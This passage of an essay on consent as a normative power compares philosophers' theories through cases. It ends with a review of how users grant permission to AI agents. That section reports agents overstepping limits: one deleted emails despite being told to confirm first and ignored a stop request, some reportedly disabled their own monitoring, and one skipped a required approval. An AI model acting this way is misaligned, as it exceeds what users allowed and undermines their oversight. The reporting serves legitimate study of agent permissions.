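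Laitinen replies with the example of a tattoo that would improve the client's life, offered as a favour by someone who hopes to strengthen their friendship with the client. Without the client's consent, the tattooist ought not to go ahead, because it would violate the client's body and autonomy. The client is informed and competent, so their consent changes what the tattooist ought to do by making the tattoo permissible. Laitinen adds that a client who wants only one tattoo might choose between several equally good artists for no further reason. The artists the client turns down must still accept the refusal.

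Consent also changes the situation in the case of the ugly tattoo. The tattooist may still have decisive reasons not to do it, but that it would violate the client's body is no longer one of them. Hurtig could answer only by showing that this consent is invalid, but his standard of competence is too high. People who order another drink knowing they will regret it are weak-willed, but the bartender doesn't wrong them by pouring it.

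His argument about refusal also has a mistaken starting point, because the doctor already has a duty not to put anything into the patient's veins without permission. The patient's "no" leaves this duty in force, so it doesn't have to create a new reason. Hurtig could ask where the duty comes from, and his own answer would probably be institutional. He thinks societies have excellent reason to require consent because people are selfish, ignorant and prone to moral mistakes, and the requirement protects them from one another.

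### Rules for the act and rules for the wrong

Hurtig's institutional defence of consent concerns the duty that consent removes, while Lewinsohn's argument concerns the act that removes it. The main theories combine these claims differently:

| Philosopher | Does the act need a social rule? | Does the wrong need a social rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume, on promises | Yes | Yes |
| Raz | No | No |
| Owens | No | Yes, for bare wrongings |
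| Lewinsohn | Yes | Yes for property, if binding property rights require a power to permit; otherwise he leaves it open |

Lewinsohn uses property to connect the claims. Landowners who couldn't let anyone onto their land would be as cut off as Shiffrin's isolated people, and it is natural to think that property rights without the power to give permission would not be morally binding. If so, and if owners can give permission only under social rules, nobody has binding property rights without those rules.

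Applied to bodies, the same reasoning would have the plainly false implication that Joel doesn't wrong Nadia by hitting her in the desert. Its premises would be that nobody can permit others to touch them without a social rule, and that rights over the body are binding only when people have this power. Lewinsohn doesn't extend the argument to bodies, and one can resist the extension by denying that these rights depend on a power to permit. Joel's duty may be not to touch Nadia unless she is willing, and she can show that she is willing without using a normative power. Lewinsohn mentions a similar possibility for property, where an owner's acquiescence might take the place of permission, but he sets it aside.

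The duty not to hit Nadia doesn't depend on a social rule, and she probably doesn't need one to accept a welcome hug. A rule would be more useful if she wanted to give or withhold permission regardless of what she hoped would happen. She might want to let Joel drink while hoping that he doesn't, or want him to drink but insist that he wait to be invited, like Owens's Kate. She would then need an act that gives permission whatever her hopes, and the easiest is an accepted word or gesture. A general moral rule about apparent intentions might also give an act this effect, if gestures can reveal those intentions without a custom.

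### Why the dispute persists

In *Who believes in robust normative powers*, Andrea Faggion argues that moral philosophy can't settle whether people have normative powers, because the two sides disagree about what needs explaining. She calls a power robust when a valid act, sometimes combined with the other person's understanding of it, is enough to change a duty, whether or not the change serves any further interest. Most of her examples concern promises.

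In an example from Scanlon, a mother promises her adult daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it but accepts to avoid hurting her mother. Scanlon thinks promises bind people because others value being assured of what they will do. The daughter doesn't value this assurance, so on his view the mother no longer has to deliver the machine once she finds out. Defenders of robust powers reply that the mother promised it and must deliver it unless her daughter releases her.

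They can try to justify the general rule by people's interests and then justify the mother's duty by the rule. But Faggion objects that this gives no reason to follow the rule when the interests behind it are absent. Owens avoids this problem by saying that people have an interest in having authority over those who make them promises, which every binding promise serves. This requires him to treat some interests in rights and obligations as basic. Followers of Mill will not accept this. Mill thought a sacrifice was wasted if it did nothing for anyone's happiness, so they see delivering the sewing machine as a waste.

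Faggion doubts that appeals to intuition will help, because each side keeps its verdict after reflection. She mentions the philosophers Stefan Riedener and Philipp Schwind, who think a promise to give someone a collector's item lapses if that person no longer has any use for it. A survey could show which verdict is more popular but not which is right. She concludes that moral philosophy can only clarify what each side presupposes.

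This explains the disagreement about promises better than it explains the disagreement about social rules. Owens treats interests in rights and obligations as basic but still thinks that bare wrongings need a convention. Someone could also agree with him about those interests and either accept or reject Lewinsohn's argument, which is about what people can aim to do.

The disagreement also looks different for consent, because permission doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice. If Nadia lets Joel drink her water when he isn't thirsty, even a follower of Mill can agree that he doesn't wrong her by taking a sip. The two sides disagree again about cases like the intruder's nap, such as when Nadia refuses Joel a sip of water she is about to pour away and he takes it anyway.

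## Which particular acts count as using the power

When Nadia tilts her flask towards Joel in the desert, she may be offering him a drink or checking how much water is left. A theory of why she has the power to permit him to drink doesn't by itself determine which of these acts would use that power, but Renzo thinks it should help. He argues that if people have the power to consent because using it is valuable to them, we should expect it to work in whatever way best secures that value. On an authority-based theory, the natural test is whether the person in charge has made a decision. If the power rests on social rules, we have to find out what those rules require.

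### Six conditions

Between them, the theories give reasons for six conditions on an act of consent:

1. The person holds the power. Every theory requires this, and authority-based theories explain it most simply: a passer-by can't lend the car because it isn't the passer-by's car.
2. The person means to permit the act. Raz, Owens and Manson ask for a belief or intention of this kind, because they think of consent as something people do knowing that it will change a duty. Hurd asks for a different intention, that the other person should actually do the act. Manson objects that people often reluctantly permit things they would rather didn't happen.
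3. The person communicates the permission, or at least tries to. Healey's theory supports this, because friends can't show respect for a decision they have no way of knowing about.
4. The addressee grasps that they have permission. Anyone who thinks consent exists to create a shared understanding has some reason to require this, but it reduces people's control over what others may do. As Renzo points out, permission to borrow a bicycle would then fail whenever the email landed in a spam filter.
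5. The two people have settled what the permission covers. Theories based on control need this, since an owner who agrees to a trip to the airport has decided nothing about a trip to the coast.
6. Nothing cancels the permission. A threat or a lie may do so, and so may a change of mind before the act. Theories based on autonomy explain why threats matter, because someone who says yes at knifepoint isn't running their own life.

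### Five cases

In each of the following cases, a friend drives off in the owner's car.

- Silent decision: the owner sees on a security camera that the friend is about to take the car without asking, and decides to let the friend have it.
- Mistaken form: the owner signs a form lending the friend the car, thinking it is a receipt for a parcel. The friend has no reason to suspect a mistake.
- Deadpan joke: the friend asks for the car and the owner says, "Sure, have it all week." The owner is joking, but the friend has every reason to take the answer seriously.
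- Missed nod: the friend asks for the car and the owner nods. The friend is looking at a phone, misses the nod and takes the car anyway.
- Stranger's threat: a stranger threatens to beat the owner up unless the owner lends the friend the car. The friend knows nothing about the threat.

Some of the verdicts in the table are inferences from what these philosophers say about other cases.

| Does the friend have permission? | Silent decision | Mistaken form | Deadpan joke | Missed nod | Stranger's threat |
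|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | No | No, by his definition of consent | No, by his definition | Yes, if the owner thought the friend was watching | Unsettled |
| Owens | No | No | No | Probably not | Unsettled |
| Healey | No | Probably | Probably | Yes | Unsettled |
| Hurd | Yes, if the owner intends the friend to take the car | No | No | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Manson | No | No | No | Yes | Unsettled |
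| Social rules | Usually not | Yes, if the rule goes by apparent intention | Yes, if the rule goes by apparent intention | Yes, if a visible nod is enough | Depends on the rule |

Manson's verdict on the form follows from his view of orders. If a colonel accidentally presses "send" on a prepared message telling the troops to attack, Manson thinks the colonel has given no order, though soldiers who obey the message aren't to blame. By the same reasoning, the owner who signs the form hasn't consented. Healey's theory suggests the opposite. In a passage Renzo quotes, Healey says both people must in principle have access to the information that determines whether one of them has consented. The friend can see the signature but not the mistake behind it, so the signature is a better candidate for what determines whether the owner consented.

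Raz's theory has conflicting implications for the form. By his definition, the owner hasn't consented, because the owner doesn't believe that signing will change what anyone may do. But his test for legal powers, which depends on why people generally perform acts of a given type, allowed for people who make contracts by mistake. People generally sign such forms only when they want to lend something. If moral powers work in the same way, the owner has lent the car by performing an act of the right type, despite signing by mistake.

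### Renzo: permission with something missing

In Renzo's own example of a silent decision, a father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father can't reach him. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, and he doesn't want to be his son's victim, so he silently waives his right to the money. Renzo thinks that when the police catch the son, the father can honestly tell them it wasn't theft.

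Tadros would disagree. As Renzo reports his argument, duties exist mainly to limit the options people consider when deciding what to do. Releasing someone from a duty therefore means trying to change how they reason, which nobody can do without trying to communicate. Renzo replies that the father doesn't care how his son reasons. The father wants to settle whether his son wrongs him, and if the power exists to give people control over such things, it should work here too. Otherwise the father could only wait for the theft and forgive it afterwards.

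Yet something has gone wrong between them. People normally want their consent to guide what others do, and the father has adjusted his will to what his son was going to do anyway. Renzo therefore distinguishes ideal consent from defective consent. Consent is ideal when three things are true:

1. The person has waived the right.
2. There is some outward sign that they have done so.
3. The addressee is looking out for the person's decision and responds to the sign.

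Waiving a right doesn't require communication. Renzo imagines that everyone has to wear a device that lights up when they waive a right. A friend who waits for your light before taking your car has ideal consent, though you haven't told the friend anything. A light that showed only that you would like the friend to have the car wouldn't be enough, since you might still decide not to allow it.

The sign matters because it lets others respond to what someone has decided, which even a good guess does not do. In an example Renzo takes from the philosopher Mollie Gerver, a hurricane is coming and Katya can save her absent neighbour's porch only by going onto his land. She infers that he must have waived his right to keep her out. She may well be right to go, but she would have inferred the same thing if he had stubbornly decided to let the porch blow away.

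Defective consent still gives permission, but it leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder. The son may have a duty to apologise, give the money back or at least explain himself. The father can't demand any of this, because he has waived his claims. Renzo finds the same pattern in commands. Suppose soldiers are about to charge without waiting for orders, and their general hastily orders the charge to save face. The order is binding, and a soldier who stayed behind would be disobeying it, but it doesn't guide the soldiers as orders should. Similarly, on Renzo's view, the friend who misses the owner's nod may take the car but probably owes the owner an explanation.

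Renzo supposes that the son needs the money to prevent a tragedy. The son then does nothing blameworthy in taking it, but he should still explain himself to his father. Renzo uses this case to answer the objection that the son owes an apology simply because he tried to steal.

This doesn't show that the father's consent was defective, because the son might owe the explanation for another reason. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, argues that mental states and behaviour change permissions separately. Doing what someone opposes can wrong them, as with unwanted sex. If so, acting without good evidence of what they want risks wronging them, and taking that risk is often wrong too, however things turn out. On this view, the father's decision means that his son isn't acting against his will, but the son still risked violating his father's rights. People often owe an explanation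 even for risks they were right to take. Renzo can reply that his distinction also makes sense of commands and of forgiving people who haven't repented. But Keiser's account explains why the son owes his father an explanation without supposing that a use of the power can be defective.

Renzo also limits what people can do with private decisions. He thinks that an owner who deliberately leads a friend to believe the car is available, while silently refusing, forfeits the right and can't then accuse the friend of taking it without permission. So if the deadpan joke was meant to fool the friend, the friend may take the car even though the owner hasn't consented. The case is harder if the owner misled the friend by mistake. Renzo thinks forfeiture may cover some such accidents, but he doesn't say which.

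### Bolinger: sharing out the risk of error

Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019), also asks what the power is for, but reaches a very different conclusion. In her example, a surgeon named Beth has Arnold's signature. If permission depends on his hidden intention, Beth still risks wronging him. Telling her that she wouldn't be to blame doesn't help much, because she wants to avoid wronging him at all.

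Bolinger therefore thinks people can give consent in two ways. They can do whatever the correct theory of sincere consent requires, or they can communicate that they have consented and not take it back. In the second case, the other person gains permission unless the available evidence shows that the signal is misleading. Suppose you are distracted and tell your flatmate to feel free to borrow your car at the weekend, without meaning to permit anything. You can't complain if the flatmate then uses it.

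Bolinger sets two limits on what can count as a signal of consent, so that people can't easily consent by accident. The publicity condition requires that it be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent. The burdens condition requires that people generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. She uses these limits to explain why some customs can't create permission, however many people follow them. If men in some society treat a woman's failure to fight back as consent to sex, the custom fails the burdens condition, because fighting back is difficult and dangerous. A man who relies on the custom doesn't have permission, even though he may sincerely believe he does.

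The limits also distinguish the car owner's mistake in signing the form from a mix-up at a hospital. In Bolinger's example, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form with what looks like the patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign, but the patient never signed and doesn't agree to the operation. The doctor has excellent evidence of consent and isn't to blame for operating, but she wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because the patient did nothing to cause the error. The car owner did sign a form and could have read it first, so on Bolinger's view the owner has lent the car, and can end the loan on discovering the mistake.

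Communities also have to choose how demanding their signals should be. Suppose 1,000 owners are asked to lend a car, and 600 of them mean to agree. Under a strict rule, only an explicit "yes, you can take the car" counts. Four of the 400 unwilling owners say this by mistake, and 60 of the 600 willing owners never say it. Under a loose rule, a smile and a shrug are enough. Forty unwilling owners then give the signal by mistake, but only 12 willing owners fail to give it.

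| Signal | Unwilling owners who lend by mistake | Willing owners who fail to lend | Share of signals that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 540 of 544, about 99% |
| Loose | 40 of 400 | 12 of 600 | 588 of 628, about 94% |

The loose rule allows 48 more wanted loans than the strict rule, but also 36 more unwanted ones. If an unwanted loan is about as bad as a missed one, the loose rule does better, with 52 errors instead of 64. For surgery, if the same rates applied and an unwanted operation were fifty times as bad as a missed one, the strict rule would do better. Counting each missed operation as one unit of harm, the errors would total 260 units under the strict rule and 2,012 under the loose rule.

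Bolinger thinks it matters who bears the burdens as well as how large they are. When a mistake would be serious and would mostly harm the person giving the signal, the other person may not rely on a weak signal if a stronger one is easily available. For example, someone who thinks a flirtatious acquaintance would probably agree to sex must ask, because asking is easy. This is also why Bolinger thinks accidental consent to surgery or sex should be very rare, though people may accidentally consent to lending their cars more often.

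Some of Bolinger's verdicts are harsh. In one case, a visitor wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand, not knowing that this counts as a bid. Bolinger thinks the auctioneer has permission to record the bid unless he can tell that the visitor doesn't understand. She argues that a community can reasonably expect newcomers to learn its signals or say that they don't know them, since the signals would otherwise be useless to everyone.

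One can also doubt that the visitor or the careless owner used a normative power at all, since neither acted in order to change anyone's duties. Bolinger replies that the value of the power also justifies the rule about signals, because people couldn't secure that value without the rule. Murphy would object, as he did to Raz, that a rule doesn't exist just because it would be useful. Bolinger has a better argument, which is that people can fairly bear the consequences of misleading others when they could easily have avoided it, as the careless owner could. But this makes the owner somewhat like the attacker, who loses protection against a defensive blow without consenting to it. Under Raz's test for types of act, the signature can still count as a use of the power if one gives up his definition of consent.

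### What the person has to understand

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, disagree with Bolinger about the mistaken form. In their view, people give valid consent only if they understand three things:

1. that they are giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what they are consenting to.

The owner who thinks the form is a receipt doesn't understand the first of these, so the signature isn't valid consent. Millum and Bromwich accept that someone who has good reason to rely on invalid consent may act permissibly. They discuss a case devised by the philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in which a woman mishears a request to borrow her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower and says yes. Miller and Wertheimer think it doesn't matter whether she consented, as long as the borrower was justified in taking the blower. Millum and Bromwich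 reply that it matters whenever the result can be reversed. If the borrower had asked to keep the blower, the woman would have good reason to ask for it back.

On this view, a person can consent without knowing much about what they are consenting to. Consent changes the boundary between two people, so both need the same understanding of where the new boundary runs. If a patient thinks that a doctor who asks to "draw your blood" wants to sketch it, his agreement doesn't permit her to use a needle. But someone having sex for the first time can consent without knowing what it will feel like, because he knows how and where he is allowing his partner to touch him.

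Their hardest case is Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He is imagining the thin needle of an ordinary syringe, and the doctor uses a much wider one. He would have refused if he had looked at it. Millum and Bromwich think the picture in his head doesn't settle the matter, just as you can understand a friend who says she is waiting in her car while imagining the wrong car. What matters is how broadly each of them understood the word "needle":

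- If Vincent took it to mean any medical needle and the doctor meant the wide one, he has permitted the wide one.
- If he took it to mean an ordinary syringe and she meant any medical needle, he has permitted only the syringe.
- If he took it to mean an ordinary syringe and she meant the wide needle, he has permitted neither.

The permission therefore extends only as far as their shared understanding. This protects Vincent from agreeing to more than he understood, but the doctor can't see how he took the word, which is the problem that worries Bolinger. Bolinger would presumably judge what Vincent permitted by what the word communicates in that hospital, and would expect the doctor to show Vincent the needle if a misunderstanding was likely.

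Millum and Bromwich argue that a patient can give valid consent without understanding everything that bears on his interests, including the risks. Someone who thinks consent exists to serve people's interests might expect otherwise. In their example, a doctor asks Miguel, a cancer patient, to try an experimental vaccine. If the vaccine has a risk that no scientist knows about, Miguel's consent is still valid, since otherwise nobody could consent to an experiment. If the doctor knows about the risk and hides it, Miguel's consent is invalid. Miguel knows exactly as much in both cases, and his interests are equally exposed. The difference is that a doctor who hides the risk is controlling Miguel's decision.

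This explanation gives plausible results in other versions of the case. If the doctor hides a risk that Miguel has already heard about elsewhere, she treats him disrespectfully, but she doesn't control his decision and his consent is valid. His consent is also valid if he is terrified of beards and the doctor doesn't mention that the lead researcher has one, because she has no reason to think he would care.

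The explanation suits authority-based theories well, because it depends on who made the decision and not on whether the decision was good for Miguel. It works less well when a patient hears the risks but doesn't take them in. In one version, Miguel listens to a careful account of the dangers, agrees, and later says that the injection must be safe because a doctor is giving it. Under the three conditions, his consent still seems to be valid. We may have to accept that result if we let patients decide how closely to listen, but a doctor who noticed his confusion beforehand should surely have tried to correct it.

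### When a third person makes the threat

The owner who lends the car under a stranger's threat knows what a loan is and means to make one. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, shows that a threat like this does not always destroy consent, so the friend may still have permission to use the car. Suppose a thug threatens to beat a man up. If the man pays the thug to leave him alone, the thug has no right to the money. But if he hires a bodyguard, the bodyguard is entitled to the fee, although the man agreed to it only because of the threat. This is a problem for Hurd's theory, because if duress from another person makes consent fail, the bodyguard seems to have no right to be paid.

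Many ordinary agreements are made only because of some earlier injustice. A tenant may rent a flat only because a former landlord illegally evicted her. If every such wrong invalidated consent, very little consent would be valid.

One could say that the victim's consent is valid towards the bodyguard and invalid towards the thug. Enoch thinks this is on the right track but leaves the difference unexplained. The difference can't always lie in what the victim agrees to do. Suppose the thug texts the victim to pay the man standing on the corner, and the victim agrees to pay that man, whoever he is. If the man turns out to be the thug, he has no right to the money, but things look different if he is a bystander who knows nothing about the threat.

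Enoch's solution is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The victim consents to paying rather than being beaten, but not to paying rather than keeping his money and being left in peace. Which comparison matters depends on what the person receiving the money owes him. The thug owes it to him not to threaten him, so the relevant comparison is with keeping the money in safety, which the victim never agreed to give up. The bodyguard doesn't owe him free protection, just as a café doesn't owe its customers free coffee, even though they would rather have the coffee and keep their money.

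The innocent bystander is closer to the bodyguard, because the thug's good behavior isn't something the bystander owes the victim. Enoch thinks the bystander may take the money, but should return it if the victim comes back and explains, as one should return lost cash when its owner appears. A bystander who already knows about the threat could easily accept the money to keep the victim safe and give it back when the danger has passed. Enoch thinks the victim is entitled to this help. This bystander can't keep the money, because the victim never agreed to give it away rather than have it looked after for a while. A bystander who is working with the thug owes the victim everything the thug owes.

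A friend who doesn't know about the stranger's threat may therefore drive the owner's car. A friend who knows about it may drive the car away to protect the owner, but should bring it back once the stranger has gone.

This explains why the same "yes" can have different effects on different people, but it relies on a prior account of what they owe one another. Enoch needs to know that the victim isn't entitled to a bodyguard's help for free, which his theory of consent doesn't establish.

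His solution is also harder to accept if the thug forces someone to have sex with a third person who knows nothing about the threat. The third person doesn't owe the victim protection from an unknown danger, so the same reasoning seems to imply that the victim's consent is valid. Keiser's view suggests instead that the victim is opposed to the sex and is wronged by it, although the third person isn't to blame. The verdict about money may seem acceptable partly because the innocent bystander can give it back. Enoch deliberately begins with money and discusses sex separately.

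## How AI agents are given permission now

An AI agent is a system that combines a large language model with software that lets it operate other programs, called tools, as well as write text. One tool might read a user's email, while others transfer money or delete files. To book a flight, an agent chooses which tools to use, looks up the user's name and date of birth, and pays with the user's card. A stranger who did these things without permission would wrong the user. In the terms used so far, the user is the power-holder and the agent is the addressee.

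Users now signal permission to agents in four main ways:

| Signal | What the user does | What decides whether a particular act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Typed instruction | Describes a task | The model's reading of the instruction |
| Approval prompt | Clicks "allow" or "deny" when the agent asks | The click |
| Standing rule | Chooses in advance how the agent should treat a kind of act | Software that matches the act to the rule |
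| Prediction | Nothing at the time | A model's estimate of what the user would allow |

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 papers and systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users limit what an agent does. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Another five need no rules from users and instead use the request and its context to predict what to permit. Most of the others need more technical rules. Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes.

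### Typed instructions

An instruction usually names a result and leaves the agent to choose the steps. A user who asks for a ride to the airport has agreed to pay a fare, but it is less clear whether the agent may also call the airport to check the flight. The user can add limits, but the agent receives them as more text to interpret, and there may be no other software to enforce them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something nobody had authorized (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

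An agent may also treat an instruction as approval, even when the user has asked to approve the act separately. The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for drafting emails and then asked Claude to write one. Claude created the draft without asking them, and the browser's log listed the act as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They got the same result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

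The log is good evidence that Claude skipped the approval step. Claude's own explanation is weaker evidence of why it did so, since a language model can give a plausible but wrong account of its behaviour. Whatever the reason, the user could prevent Claude from skipping the step only by blocking the tool.

### Approval prompts

Four of the five commercial agents at least sometimes asked users to approve individual acts. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every act that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser that had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without asking.

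In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how people answer such prompts. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default; respondents could give more than one answer. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

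These figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through professional contacts and online groups, so their participants may not represent practitioners in general. They also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

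People are more careful with some requests than with others. About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than do other things, and about 62% would never give it access to sensitive data.

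Even a careful approval can leave its scope unclear. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files. Neither agent broke a technical limit, but both did more than the user asked.

A refusal can be unclear too. A third interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while trying to fix a program. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that "deny" might mean "don't read my password file" or "don't attempt anything that needs my password". An agent that looks for another way to finish the task does what the user wants in the first case but not in the second.

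### Standing rules

Rules that people set in advance might give them control without constant interruptions. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day of 18 acts, which included sorting email and travelling to an airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying travel insurance, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was away.

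One group approved or refused every act. In a second group, a language model allowed some acts and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of act: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every act | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
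|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach that went ahead | 96 of 238 acts (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than the group that approved every act, and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the 20-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

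The rules themselves did little harm, because most of them left the decision for later. The 35 people in this group set 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, users approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted only 15. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing the user needed, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so it was reasonable to leave the decision open.

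It is less clear why they then approved so much. When asked to allow the reading of private messages, 17 of 23 people in this group said yes, compared with 12 of 34 in the group asked to approve every act. This comparison leaves out anyone who had already chosen "never", which raises the approval rate among those who remain. That can't fully explain the difference, because the table counts everyone and still shows more overreach in the third group. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among participants assigned at random, though only 16 of them had written rules. People may have relaxed once they had rules in place, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

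Overreach in this experiment means going beyond the original request, which users don't always mind. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about ringing the airport agreed to it, and many of them may have been glad of the suggestion. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how an assistant should treat some of the same acts. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later asked to approve that act, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. No real money or private data was at risk, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

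Applying a standing rule also requires matching it to the agent's acts. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by what they can do. On 100 tools it had not seen, its labels exactly matched those of human judges 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The experiment with users didn't depend on this program, because Yan had sorted the 18 acts in the experiment by hand.

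### Predictions

If people dislike prompts and rarely commit to rules, a system might learn to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built such a system for decisions about sharing personal data. They showed 205 people in the United States imaginary tasks in which an assistant could pass their data to a tool. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

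When the task really needed the data, participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%, so more than half the time they asked the assistant to check again, much as Yan's participants preferred "ask". They also often misjudged what a task needed. When they wrongly believed it needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and a system that learned from those answers would repeat the mistake.

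The prediction system combines two methods. A language model reads a user's earlier choices, along with facts such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program finds other people who made similar choices and uses their decisions as a guide. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 answers from 181 participants, counting only "always" and "never", and it predicted 85.1% of them correctly.

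In every 1,000 of these answers, people had agreed to share about 693 times and refused about 307 times. At the reported error rates, the system would wrongly withhold data about 103 times and wrongly share it about 47 times. A system that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. The prediction system was right 67% of the time without any of the user's own past choices, and 78% of the time with choices from one to four earlier tasks.

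The system was much more accurate when it answered only if it was confident. It was then right 94.4% of the time, but it covered only about a quarter of the requests. It also did badly with people whose choices varied a lot from one area of life to another, and was right only 49% of the time for one such user. Wu and colleagues present the system as a first attempt and expect users to keep making some decisions themselves.

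The test also left out every answer that asked the assistant to check next time. The 85.1% therefore measures how well the system predicts decisions people were willing to settle in advance. It doesn't show that the system can predict decisions they wanted to make case by case.

Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Two of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules from users' answers to approval prompts without letting users prevent or undo the change.

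### Taking permission back

An owner who lends a car can normally ask for it back, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after giving it, and two of those only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, which works with files on a user's computer, was an exception. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had given it. New sessions started without that permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened the session.

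### Formal models of consent

Some computer scientists want agents to represent consent explicitly, so that an agent can work out whose permission it needs and what that permission covers. This work goes back to Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022). Singh complained that AI systems used consent without any way of reasoning about it. On websites, companies had mostly told people what data they would take and asked them to agree. People agree to such terms because the terms are too complex to follow and can't be negotiated.

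Singh's example is an agent that helps a user called Alice share photographs. If it posts a picture of Alice with her friends, Alice's consent is not enough, because the picture affects the friends' privacy too. The agent has to find out whether they also agree.

Singh draws on Hurd and Alexander to propose nine criteria for valid consent, in three groups based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of what makes communication valid. Two criteria concern the act. The person must communicate consent, and nobody may coerce them. Four concern the person's mind. They must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent, and have true and complete beliefs about what matters. The last three concern the relationship and its setting. The person must meet legal requirements such as a minimum age, and whoever receives consent must neither dominate nor mislead them. Singh did not build a system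 to check any of these criteria, and an agent that sees only a click has little evidence about most of them.

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, turned the idea into a formal model, which they presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They define consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of breaking a rule that protects someone's sovereignty over their body, goods or knowledge. They borrow several cases from Manson, and set four requirements:

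1. Consent takes an outward act, and such an act is enough.
2. Each consent covers a particular agent, action, goal and set of rules. Changing any of these makes it a new consent.
3. The permitted action must be possible. This excludes lending a motorcycle that the owner knows won't start.
4. Consent lasts until someone changes or withdraws it, or until a condition for its ending is met. A parent who has lent a child the car can go to sleep without ending the loan.

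The model records each consent as a list of five items, ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩. G gives consent, R receives it, t is the action, g is R's stated goal, and N is the set of rules they have agreed on. N normally contains an authorisation from G and a commitment from R to achieve the goal if R performs the action.

Apeiron and colleagues illustrate this with a real dispute, in which Facebook allegedly stored data about users' faces without their consent while suggesting names for the people in photographs. In the model, Facebook first checks who has authority over the photograph. The user does and has not already authorised a scan, so Facebook has to ask and state its goal. Suppose it wants to suggest names and collect data about faces, and the user agrees only to the first. If Facebook accepts, the consent becomes active and covers scanning the photograph from when it is uploaded until the user deletes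 the account. Storing data about faces remains forbidden because no authorisation covers it.

An active consent can end in four ways. It is "honoured" if both sides follow all the rules and "violated" if either breaks one. It is "unrealised" if it expires before Facebook scans anything. If either side withdraws, the consent moves to "renegotiate". Two other states cover the period before agreement and the failure to agree.

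Some features of the model fit contracts better than ordinary permission. Under the model, Facebook violates the consent if it scans the photograph but suggests no name. With ordinary permission, a traveller who borrows a car to go to the airport and turns back halfway has not usually broken any commitment to the owner. Apeiron and colleagues also say that consent requires both a mental act and an outward one, but their procedures check only what the two sides have openly agreed. They have not yet built the model into a working system or tested it with users.

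### When one consent leads to another

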